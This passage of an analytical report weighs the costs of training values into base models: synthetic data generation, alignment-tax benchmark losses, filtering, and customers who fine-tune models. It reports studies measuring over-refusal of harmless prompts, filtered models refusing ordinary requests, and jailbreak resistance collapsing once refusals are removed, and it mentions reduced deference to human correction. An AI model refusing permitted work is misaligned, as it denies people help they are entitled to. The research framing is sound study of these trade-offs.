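Moving the reflections to midtraining saved nothing in this design. It required the same 13,000 hours of annotation, plus about 1,900 hours for a training stage, much of which went to processing padding. Minder and colleagues attribute the extra stage to their implementation and expect better packing to remove most of the added hours.

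For a job twice the size of the final one, the team's estimates ranged from 10,800 GPU-hours with gpt-oss-120b as the generator to 1.7 million with Kimi K2.5. Tuning the software cut the estimate for the model they chose from 37,500 hours to 21,900, still about double the estimate for gpt-oss-120b. A judging model accepted 95.4% of the chosen model's reflections, compared with 90.6% of gpt-oss-120b's, and the gap was wider for the more harmful documents.

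### Designs that need less text

A set of stories and explanations can be much smaller than a set of reflections on a tenth of the corpus. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion synthetic tokens in their main model and 500 million in the midtraining version. OpenAI used even fewer, as did Li and colleagues.

Published datasets give an idea of what such text costs to write. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compare several. The most expensive, REWIRE, used a generator with 70 billion parameters and took about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. Their own dataset, FinePhrase, used a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and took about 14,700 GPU-hours for 486 billion. Applying those two speeds to the value-training designs gives these rough estimates:

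| Design | Synthetic tokens | GPU-hours, 70-billion generator | GPU-hours, 1.7-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AIs throughout training | 5.5 billion | 4,800 | 170 |
| The same kind of stories in midtraining only | 500 million | 440 | 15 |
| OpenAI's midtraining experiment | 340 million | 300 | 10 |
| Documents about a model spec | 41 million | 36 | 1 |

A whole training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Generating the text with the large generator would add about a quarter to that for the first design and about 2% for the second. Training on the new tokens takes little compute in either case. At the speed the persona team reached, one GPU could train a 32-billion-parameter model on 41 million tokens in under six hours.

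At this scale, people and failed attempts cost more than the final text, as Google DeepMind's team found with its midtraining documents. Six members of the persona team reviewed sample reflections by hand, and they revised the instructions for their judging model about 50 times. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that SYNTH, a wholly synthetic corpus, took 16,044 GPU-hours in total, of which 6,145 went into producing the final corpus and the rest into exploratory work.

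Nobody knows whether the amount of text must grow with the model or a fixed amount is enough, and Tice and colleagues list this as an open question. If a model trained on 20 trillion tokens needed the same 1% share as theirs, a developer would have to produce 200 billion tokens, which would take about 176,000 GPU-hours with the large generator and 6,000 with the small one. Li and colleagues got a large effect from very little text, which suggests a fixed amount may be enough, at least for midtraining.

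### Rewriting that developers already pay for

Developers have been rewriting text for years to make their models more capable. The Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot had a model rephrase factual text one chunk at a time and turn mathematics into something like a student's study notes. Niklaus and colleagues report that NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus and that Qwen3's developers used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

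The amount of synthetic training text grew in 2026. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of about 19.7 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes models trained on 22 trillion tokens, with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the data. Even at FinePhrase's speed, generating 6.5 trillion tokens would take almost 200,000 GPU-hours, about fifteen times what the persona team used for its reflections.

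A developer already paying for such a pass could have the generator add reflections in the same pass. If the generator rewrites a 1,000-token document at the same length, it processes 2,000 tokens, and an average-length reflection adds 53, or less than 3%. If only one document in ten gets a reflection, the overall increase falls below 0.3%. But if the generator also has to reread 6,000 tokens of instructions for each annotated document, the work on that document quadruples. The saving therefore depends on caching the instructions or using a much shorter constitution.

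The two jobs may also need different generators. Niklaus and colleagues found that generators above 1 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit when they rephrased web pages as tables, tutorials, question lists and mathematics problems, as measured by the trained models' performance on knowledge and reasoning tests. Recognising the ethical stakes in a news report is a different task, and the persona team rejected a 9-billion-parameter generator because of its quality. A developer that moved from a 1-billion generator to a 10-billion one just to improve the values text would pay about ten times as much for the whole pass, so it might do better to annotate separately.

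Reflections also need more checking than synthetic solutions. *K2-Horizon* mostly leaves its synthetic text unverified, because a solution that ends in the wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. A reflection that excuses cruelty contains nothing similarly useful. Mistakes in selecting which documents get a reflection matter less. When Minder and colleagues rechecked 975 documents that their classifier had placed in the most harmful category, 61% turned out to be benign, but this mostly meant that harmless pages got a reflection too.

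Developers can also share the cost. *It's All Training* points out that generation's share of the total cost falls with each further model trained on the same corpus. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens for *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's released Nemotron data. If NVIDIA had annotated that data with moral reflections, Motif's developers could have used them for free. But the reflections would have expressed values NVIDIA chose, and Motif's developers would have had to remove any they didn't want.

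### What it takes to undo a choice

Even when the training text is cheap, a mistake can be expensive. A value trained into the model might make it preachy, interfere with ordinary work, or reflect a policy the company has since dropped. The cost depends on when the developer discovers the problem and how much training it must repeat.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, repeating midtraining would take about 1,800 of the full run's 20,000 GPU-hours, and repeating the short final stage about 40, assuming every token takes the same compute. With the compute of one full run, a developer could try eleven versions of midtraining or several hundred versions of the final stage. Training from scratch was too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat their runs, even to measure how much chance affected the results.

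These figures support OpenAI's remark that midtraining is easier to derisk. In its own experiment, OpenAI built all three versions from one pretrained model, so it could have discarded any of them without losing that model. OpenAI also acknowledged that earlier training might shape values more durably.

The advantage is smaller if the developer finds the mistake after post-training, because it must then repeat both midtraining and post-training, including any large-scale reinforcement learning. The developer could try to catch the mistake earlier by testing the base model, but the test may not reveal how the finished assistant will behave, because the effect of early values depends heavily on post-training.

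In the persona study, about a tenth of the reflections mention a fact about the model's identity, such as its name or its laboratory. Minder and colleagues added these facts for tests they later abandoned, and the facts are still in the released data. This does little harm in a research model, but a company that had scattered an old product name or an outdated rule through trillions of tokens would have to correct the model with further training or retrain it from scratch.

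Training the model out of it may be easy, as Baines and colleagues found with their trading charter. If all early values were this easy to remove, R would be close to zero, but B would be small too, because ordinary commercial training could remove the values by accident. A developer can't count on its own later training to remove values that would survive everyone else's.

### The value of waiting

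*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out economists' standard way to think about decisions like this. When an investment is hard to reverse and its return is uncertain, a firm that invests now gives up the option of waiting for better information. The firm should count the value of that option as part of the cost of investing, so an investment with a positive expected return can still be a mistake to make today.

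Suppose a hypothetical developer will sell its base model for two years. Built-in values are equally likely to raise profit by $30 million a year or lower it by $20 million a year, and the developer will know which by the end of the first year. Repeating midtraining and the stages after it costs $4 million. For simplicity, this example ignores interest and the cost of the training text.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
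|---|---|---|
| Build in the values from the first token | ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 | $10 million |
| Sell an ordinary model for a year, test the values on a copy, and add them if they work | ½ × (30 − 4) | $13 million |
| Add the values in midtraining now, and remove them after a year if they fail | ½ × 60 − ½ × (20 + 4) | $18 million |

Training from the first token earns $10 million on average, so it looks worthwhile on its own. Waiting earns $13 million because the developer never pays for the bad outcome. If those were the only two choices, R in the developer's calculation would be $13 million, the value of the option to wait, which the developer gives up by committing. Midtraining does better than both because the developer gets the first year's gain if the values work and limits the loss to one year if they don't.

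Flexibility is worth more when outcomes are less certain. Suppose the yearly outcomes were a gain of $50 million or a loss of $40 million. Committing from the first token would still be worth $10 million on average, but waiting would now be worth $23 million and midtraining $28 million.

The example assumes that values added late in training work as well as those added early, which is still uncertain. First-token training would match midtraining in the original example only if its yearly gain when successful were $38 million instead of $30 million, about a quarter more. The result also depends on the repair costing $4 million. If the developer had to repeat a large amount of reinforcement learning and the total came to $20 million, the repair would cost as much as the second year's loss. Midtraining would then earn $10 million, the same as committing from the start.

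Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and it may not learn enough from small experiments. At the persona study's smaller scale, the first-token version beat the ordinary model by only about 2 percentage points in the moral dilemmas. A company that stopped there would have concluded that the method did almost nothing. A sensible compromise is to try first-token values on the smallest model in a product range, where a failure affects fewer customers and the next base model is cheaper to train.

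### Mistakes that outlast the model

The two-year example assumes that a new base model doesn't inherit behaviour from the previous one. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, the research organisation Forethought argues that behaviour can carry over from one generation to the next, for four reasons.

Developers use existing models to write training text for new ones, and a new model can pick up more than the skill the text was meant to teach. Forethought points to experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. An ordinary base model trained on trillions of synthetic tokens may already have taken on some of the character of the model that generated them. If a developer corrects a fault in its constitution but keeps using the old model to generate training text, it could reintroduce the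 fault.

The other reasons concern people. Inside the company, lawyers, engineers and executives have agreed on the existing rules, the training process is suited to those rules, and billions of conversations have exposed the rules' weak points. Customers get used to a model's manner and write software that depends on which requests it refuses. OpenAI had trouble withdrawing GPT-4o because users were attached to it. A company will also attract attention if it drops something the public has come to expect from models, such as political impartiality.

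This argument relies on plausible mechanisms, with no estimate of their strength. Forethought itself expects that developers can usually change a specific, easily noticed behaviour by training against it, but that broad attitudes will be harder to shift. Most of the human reasons apply equally to values taught in post-training, because customers respond to what a model does, regardless of when it learned to do it. Only the extra persistence from teaching values earlier belongs in R.

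Forethought recommends preparing for change by writing alternative specs, building training data for them and testing them on internal models. This would help a company regain some flexibility, which matters because written rules change faster than base models do. Forethought quotes OpenAI's aim for its model spec to apply "0-3 months ahead of the present", and notes that Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. Anthropic has said that it may later want Claude to defer less to human correction.

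A developer can lower R by sorting values by how long it expects to keep them. Forethought's candidates for values that will last include deep, consistent honesty and the absence of loyalty to any small group. Refusal rules, product identity and the exact degree of deference to humans are more likely to need revision, so they belong in midtraining or later. This division fits the evidence on timing reasonably well, since only broad moral priorities seemed to benefit much from being introduced early.

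## How much capability is lost

Even if the training text is cheap and the developer never regrets its choice of constitution, the model can still end up worse at the work customers pay for. In the developer's calculation, T is the revenue lost this way. The alignment tax can be lower scores on ability tests, more refusals of harmless requests, or a more complicated training process.

Lower scores are the easiest to define. *SAVeR²* (2026), which concerns safety training for reasoning models, compares a model's reasoning score before and after that training. If the score falls, the drop is the tax, and if it doesn't, there is no tax. Values taught from the first token need a different comparison, because no earlier version of the model exists without them:

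tax = (score of an ordinary model) − (score of a model with built-in values)

To measure how much capability is lost by building values into a base model, a developer has to train a second base model without them and give both models the same post-training. The need for a second model is one reason most published measurements come from small models that researchers trained once.

### The tax in post-training

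*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. They found that mild measures, such as a long prompt with examples of a good assistant, did not harm large models' performance. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer loss when they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from people's preferences. The model got worse at some tests of translation and reading comprehension. They reduced the loss by continuing to train the model on pretraining text while it learned what people preferred.

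*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found similar losses and a decline in general question answering. The best remedy they tested was merging the parameters of different models into one. According to the survey, remedies of this kind reduce the losses but don't eliminate them.

The problem returned with reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. The survey adds that better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. Researchers have since looked for safety training methods that preserve more capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists one study that got a better trade-off from safety examples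 with shorter reasoning, and another that froze the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains on rewards that software can verify.

These reasoning models lose capability because safety training comes last and disturbs abilities they already have. Values taught in pretraining can't disturb reasoning the model hasn't learned yet. If they also reduce the safety training needed at the end, the net effect on capability could even be positive. None of the experiments with built-in values measured such a gain.

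### Benchmark scores

Tice and colleagues published the most detailed scores. They tested their models on seven benchmarks after post-training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | AI discussion removed | Good examples throughout | Good examples in midtraining only | Good examples in the last 1% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
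| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE (letters and spelling) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The good examples lowered the average benchmark score by four points when they ran throughout training and by two when they came late. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but scores on some benchmarks fell much further. The model with examples throughout lost 11 points on ARC Easy, so its wrong answers rose from 15 in 100 to 26. It also fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, where each question offers two ways of doing an everyday task. Guessing scores 50% there, so the model lost most of its advantage over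 chance. These two benchmarks account for more than two-thirds of the total loss.

The late versions did better on both but lost 6 points on MMLU, a drop the paper describes as "largely consistent" across models. A customer who wants broad knowledge would prefer the version with the lower average.

Tice and colleagues suggest two explanations, and neither involves values. The creators of the web corpus, DCLM, had tuned it against several of these benchmarks, so adding any other text to the mixture may lower scores. The model with examples throughout also saw its data in a different order. If the first explanation is right, the same amount of neutral synthetic text would lower scores similarly, and a developer could fix this by adjusting the mixture. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on neutral text, which would have tested this explanation.

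Chance is a third possibility. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a 6-point drop is far too large to come from the choice of questions. But two training runs with the same recipe and different random starting points can produce different models, and Tice and colleagues trained each of theirs only once. The MMLU result is less likely to be due to chance than the others, because both late versions started from the same pretrained model as the ordinary one and both lost the same 6 points. One of them had completed all of the ordinary model's base training and was then trained on only a billion more tokens, half of them synthetic.

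Minder and colleagues found a smaller loss of capability. Their five versions scored about the same on standard benchmarks at both model sizes, before and after post-training, except that the midtraining and double versions scored slightly lower at 3 billion parameters. They suggest that this drop could be chance, or that the persona took up capacity that would otherwise have held facts. The training schedule may also have caused it, because the reflection stage in those two versions had nearly three times as many steps as the final stage it replaced.

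The two studies' timing results conflict. In the first, including examples throughout training lowered the average most, while in the second, the first-token version had no noticeable loss. One difference is that reflections follow text on every subject, whereas the synthetic documents cover the same few thousand dilemmas thousands of times. Test format may matter too. Minder and colleagues scored several multiple-choice tests without the usual chat markers, because the markers can push a model into an assistant mode and make comparisons unfair. Differences in how models handle the answer format could explain part of the PIQA result in the first study.

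Maini and colleagues report no degradation on general tasks. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8% on nine benchmarks when trained on raw web data, and 42.9% when trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral education. But its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell by about a third, from 7.0% to 4.7%. Two other benchmarks could hardly have shown a loss, because the models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. They scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 19% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%.

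OpenAI has the result closest to a commercial product. Its three models showed no significant differences on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on CodeForces programming problems. This is reassuring, but the science test is too short to detect a small tax. It has 198 questions. If two models each get about 80% right and answer independently, the standard error of the difference between them is

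√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 4 percentage points

A real loss of two to four points could easily go unnoticed, although asking each question several times would make it easier to detect. OpenAI's post-training also covered the abilities it then tested. The result is evidence that adding a small amount of alignment documents late in training does no lasting harm to those abilities, but the experiment didn't test values taught from the first token.

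### Refusing harmless requests

A model can do well on all of these benchmarks and still be tiresome to use. A pharmacist may need to know which dose of a painkiller is dangerous, but a model that classifies the question only as one about poisoning will refuse to answer.

Minder and colleagues measured over-refusal on 1,176 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from two public collections. Their 1.7-billion-parameter variants with reflections refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of the prompts, while the safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues refused 33.2%. At both model sizes, the plain version refused about as often as the versions with reflections, so the reflections seem to have added little or no over-refusal.

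Most of the gap between the two projects came from post-training, since the same base model refused only 17.3% after Minder and colleagues' post-training. A developer worried about over-refusal should therefore examine its post-training first.

Maini and colleagues got a more favourable result from their own test, which used a sample of 300 harmless requests. A language model judged whether each reply was helpful, unhelpful, or a partial or full refusal, and they concluded that safety pretraining did not appear to reduce helpfulness. But in the paper's introduction, they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

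The commercial damage depends on who the customers are. If refusals of sensitive-sounding requests rise from 15% to 33%, a retailer for which such requests make up 2% of traffic will get fewer than 4 extra refusals per 1,000 requests. A firm that serves doctors, with half its traffic made up of such requests, will get 90 per 1,000 and will probably look for another supplier.

### What filtering takes away

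Filtering has a more obvious potential drawback, since it removes text the model could have learned from. The measured losses are small when plenty of text remains. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of pretraining documents with their strongest filter and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They kept the total number of tokens the same by training for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text. Tice and colleagues removed about 9% of the original web text to train a model without most discussion of AI. The model's average score fell by one point, with the largest drop in the test of letters and spelling.

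Filtering reduces capability more in subjects close to the filtered one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. They compared document filtering, which drops a whole page, with token filtering, which keeps the page but stops the model from learning its medical words and phrases. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, both methods reduced scores on medical licensing and entrance exams to about the level of guessing. Neither noticeably affected the humanities or sciences outside biology, but token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. That loss would matter to a biotechnology company, though it might not to most buyers. Filters that removed far more text, up to half of all tokens, lowered performance in all areas.

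Filtering can also cause over-refusal. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other requests.

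Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing unpleasant text from the training data can make a model harder to correct afterwards. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then reduced toxic output by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows toxicity on prompts about demographic groups, from 0 to 100, and the error in predicting web text. Lower is better for both.

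| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |

The model trained partly on 4chan started out more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. But weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and did much less damage to its predictions. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts. Reducing toxicity to about 20 raised the clean model's error to 2.72 and the 4chan model's to 2.65. The 4chan data also made preference training work better, but it did little for supervised fine-tuning. The benefit shrank once 4chan made up more than a tenth of the training text.

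Li, Chen and colleagues think the clean model never formed a distinct concept of toxicity, so suppressing toxicity also disturbed other things. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 4chan, which supports this explanation.

Their result seems to contradict the success of token filtering, but Rathi and Radford offer a plausible way to reconcile the two. A model without medical training can refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic remarks mostly use familiar words, so the model needs examples to learn which uses are abusive. A developer can therefore filter out specialised knowledge with little harm to the model, but removing all bad conduct from the text may cause problems in post-training. Rewriting and annotation avoid these problems by keeping the conduct and adding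 a judgment on it.

### A more complicated training process

Tice and colleagues count complexity as part of the tax because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing process. Their method only adds documents to the training mixture and needs no new algorithm.

Reflections require more engineering. Minder and colleagues had to hide each reflection from the text that followed it and renumber the later tokens, so that the model would learn the rest of the document as if the reflection weren't there. They also gave each annotated document its own training window and filled the leftover space with padding. These windows made up 19.4% of the total and were a little under half empty, so about 9% of all positions held padding. The team used the same layout for the plain version, which keeps the comparison fair. A company that normally packs its documents tightly would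 have to write better software or accept the wasted space.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filtering classifier used 0.83% of the operations needed for training. But the whole filtering job ran for a day and a half on a cluster of 80 GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, partly because it included a keyword search that runs on ordinary processors. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model the same size as O'Brien's.

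Tagging can require extra computation every time someone uses the model. Maini and colleagues, for example, pair their warning marker with a look-ahead search that adds computation for every token of an answer. A developer filters each corpus once, but would have to run this search on every customer request.

### What two to four points are worth

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of a filter by how much training computation an ordinary model needs to match the filtered model's prediction error in a subject. In medicine, their largest model with token removal was no better than an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation.

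The same method works for an unwanted loss. Suppose a benchmark average rises by k points each time the developer multiplies training computation by ten. Winning back a loss of d points then requires this much extra computation, as a share of the original training run:

10^(d/k) − 1

| Points gained from ten times the computation | To win back 2 points | To win back 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 58% |
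| 10 | 58% | 151% |
| 5 | 151% | 531% |

The values of k are assumptions, and k usually falls as scores approach the maximum. The calculation also assumes that the developer has enough good text for the longer run and that general training restores the particular abilities that declined.

Even in the most favourable row, recovering the lost capability takes more compute than writing the training text. With k at 20, Tice and colleagues would need about 11,700 extra GPU-hours to win back four points, while a large generator could write all the documents for that model in 4,800, by the earlier estimate. For the midtraining version, winning back the two lost points would take about 5,200 GPU-hours and writing the documents 440. For a company that spends $100 million on a training run, recovering two points would cost $26 million and four points $58 million.

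These prices are upper limits, because a developer would try cheaper options first. It could adjust the training mixture, add post-training examples for the weakened skill, or accept the loss if customers don't notice it. If the loss comes from a disturbed training mixture, as Tice and colleagues suspect, a few small experiments might be enough to fix most of it.

### Close rivals

Whether customers notice the loss depends on how good the alternatives are. A buyer might try two equally priced assistants on 200 of its own tasks and choose the one that completes more. If both can complete 80% of such tasks, each has an even chance of winning the contract. If built-in values lower one of them to 77%, its chance falls to just under a quarter. A buyer that uses 2,000 tasks would choose the weaker assistant only about once in a hundred times. A three-point drop could thus cost a developer anywhere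 from half to nearly all of the sales it would have won in such contests.

If the developer instead starts at 90% and its rival is at 75%, it still wins almost every time after a three-point loss, even with the shorter test. The same loss does this developer almost no harm, so T can't be read off a benchmark table. A company with a clear lead can build in values with less competitive risk than one that is level with its competitors, at least while the lead lasts.

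A small loss of accuracy on each step can become a large loss over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 50 correct steps in a row to finish a job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 61% of jobs. At 98.5% per step, it finishes 47%. The effect will usually be weaker in practice, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But a half-point difference on a test of single steps could still matter to someone buying finished work.

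### From small models to large ones

The capability loss is likely to be smaller in the largest models. They have more capacity, so a persona should crowd out less knowledge. If a fixed amount of text is enough to teach a value, that text is also a smaller share of a larger corpus. Large developers can test many data mixtures before the main training run, and afterward they do far more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code than any of the academic teams did.

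There is little evidence for this. In the persona study, the drop in the midtraining versions appeared only in the larger of the two model sizes, which is the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts. Tests on small models also can't reveal damage to abilities those models lack. For example, testing a model that solves 7% of school mathematics problems can't show whether built-in values would interfere with a week-long software engineering task.

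Some losses might appear only in that kind of work. A model trained on millions of stories about AIs pausing to consult a human may interrupt a long job more often than its user wants. The user would get less done, even though the model would score just as well on MMLU. None of the capability tests in these studies would detect this.

The best evidence from the largest models is indirect. Anthropic trains the models it sells on documents about its constitution, even though buyers in that market compare capabilities closely, so it evidently considers any loss of capability tolerable. The size of any loss is unknown outside the company because customers can't buy the same model trained without the documents.

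## Customers who adapt the model to their own purposes

A model can keep every point of its benchmark scores and still behave in ways that a paying customer doesn't want. In the developer's calculation, L is the revenue lost from such customers. The argument that L must be large has four premises:

1. Many valuable customers change the models they buy.
2. They want behaviour that conflicts with the developer's values.
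3. Values built into a base model resist the change.
4. These customers therefore buy from someone else.

All four must hold for the same customer, so the share of revenue at risk is a product:

L / revenue = a × b × c × d

Suppose 20% of a developer's revenue comes from customers who change the model, and 15% of that comes from customers whose wishes conflict with the built-in values. Suppose also that half of this conflicting revenue comes from customers who can't cheaply train the conflict away, and that customers accounting for 60% of that half leave. With these invented figures, the developer loses 0.9% of its total revenue. If it mostly licenses its model to firms that build on it, the first share might be 90% instead of 20%, and the loss would be about 4% with the other shares unchanged.

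### Who trains a model further

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, shows why a company would adapt a model to its own purposes. It used to route all its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and pay for each use. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, relays a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, which means it was spending $1.50 to serve its customers for every dollar they paid. Its token use had grown twentyfold.

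In August Harvey released Tenet, its own version of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes reinforcement learning on about 1,750 practice assignments. Each has a short request from a law firm partner, a folder of case documents and a marking scheme with about 50 pass-or-fail points. Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Training took two months on about 150 GPUs. If the GPUs ran without a break, training used nearly 220,000 GPU-hours, eleven times what Tice and colleagues used to train a whole model, and on newer chips.

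Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen assignments as Kimi K3. This was an increase of 9 percentage points, so it must still miss at least one point of the marking scheme on roughly four assignments in five. Fireworks AI's *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work* reports a cost of $5.92 per assignment, compared with $5.62 for Kimi K3. The cost per fully correct assignment therefore fell by almost half.

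Harvey's margin turned positive again after Tenet's launch and what Constantin calls "other changes to how it uses AI". Tenet probably explains only part of the recovery, because Harvey calls it a research preview and says it is still adding computing capacity to bring this work into production.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, changed its model more deeply. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and continued pretraining it, mostly on code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning in settings that imitate real Cursor sessions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same starting model and recipe for Composer 2.5.

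Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* lists other firms doing similar work: Thomson Reuters for law and tax, the insurer Travelers for underwriting, Optimizely for marketing and Tech Mahindra for Hindi. Constantin adds Abridge, which is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, and Decagon, which sends 80% of its customers' queries to its own models.

Most businesses don't go this far. In Digiday's *Marketers’ AI use rises, but tech skills stall*, 85% of the marketers surveyed said their company used ready-made AI tools, 40% that it built tools on an existing model, and 19% that it built and trained its own. The last figure looks high, perhaps because some respondents counted lighter customization as training. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* summarises a mid-2025 survey of 1,183 people, which found that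 companies preferred to buy access through an API rather than build or fine-tune models.

By contrast, Futurum's *AI Workload Priorities Diversify as Enterprises Push Compute Beyond Training* (2026) reports that only 35% of respondents named running models at scale as their main AI workload, and the rest named fine-tuning or some other kind of training. But Futurum surveyed people who make decisions about AI infrastructure. Companies that only write instructions for someone else's model have little need for such people, so the survey probably underrepresents these companies.

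These surveys count companies or people, so none of them measures a, which is a share of revenue. That share is probably larger than their figures. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that open models become a "no-brainer" to consider once a company has heavy traffic and data from its users. The customers most likely to train a model are therefore among those with the largest bills. Kulp also found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, described the growth in spending on them as "marginal but meaningful".

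The first premise is partly true and likely to become more so. But a customer that leaves to save money doesn't count towards L, since it would also have left a developer that built no values into its model.

### What Harvey and Cursor changed

Both companies mostly trained for skill and low cost. Harvey rewarded Tenet for satisfying the marking scheme and finding the underlying legal issues, with a slight preference for short documents. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code and clear communication, and penalised long work on easy requests and to-do lists that the model wrote but didn't finish. When the model began leaving long trains of thought in code comments, Cursor could add a penalty for that too.

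None of these rewards requires the model to adopt different ethics, and some would fit in a developer's constitution. Harvey also trained another model, GLM-5.2, to extract facts from thousands of documents. The model learned to abstain when a question didn't apply to a document and to cite the exact supporting passage, which is close to what a developer means by honesty.

Cursor chose its starting model by testing how well candidates predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently they would run. Values were not among these criteria, although someone else's training had given every candidate a character. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that models can carry their creators' biases, but that routing work through software tools "probably wouldn't be too tainted" by political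 beliefs.

These cases weaken the second premise, but we know about Harvey and Cursor because they found a model they could use. If Kimi K3 had refused to discuss fraud, Harvey would have chosen another model, and there would be no public record of the lost sale.

### Four customers with different wishes

Four invented customers show where conflicts could arise. The first is a law firm that defends people accused of financial crimes. It wants a model that never makes up a precedent and admits when the file contains no answer. It also wants the model to make the strongest honest case for an unsympathetic client.

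In the persona study's dilemma about a fabricated drug trial, a model that tells this firm's lawyers about the fabrication is doing good legal work, but the firm couldn't use one that tells the regulator, because that breaks the client's confidence. A constitution that simply ranks truthfulness first doesn't settle whom the model should tell, so its text has to specify to whom the model owes the truth.

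The second customer makes a writing tool for novelists, whose villains must sound as if they mean what they say. The choice of technique matters here because rewriting a hateful page removes its original voice from the training text, while reflections keep it. Minder and colleagues describe their aim as adding one well-defined persona to the many others a model can imitate, so in principle their model should still be able to imitate a bigot or a blackmailer. Nobody has published a test of whether models trained either way write worse villains.

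The third customer, a security company, attacks its clients' networks with their permission and needs a model that won't refuse to help. Anyone who has a model's parameters can remove much of its tendency to refuse. When Minder and colleagues disabled refusals in their models, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every version, but the first-token versions still did better than the others on the constitution and the moral dilemmas. The company might therefore be able to remove the refusals and keep much of the model's honesty. Filtering the training data would be a bigger obstacle, because the company would have to teach the model the missing knowledge itself.

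Harman Kaur of Tanium, a cybersecurity and systems management company, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models "tend to perform better" but was unsure about providing them to customers.

The last customer is a health ministry in a country where families usually make medical decisions together. It may find that people ignore advice from a model trained to put individual choice first. The ministry may also want the model to leave out facts that embarrass the government. A developer could reasonably agree to adapt the model to family decision-making but refuse to leave out those facts. If the refusal lost the contract, the loss would count towards L even though the developer chose it.

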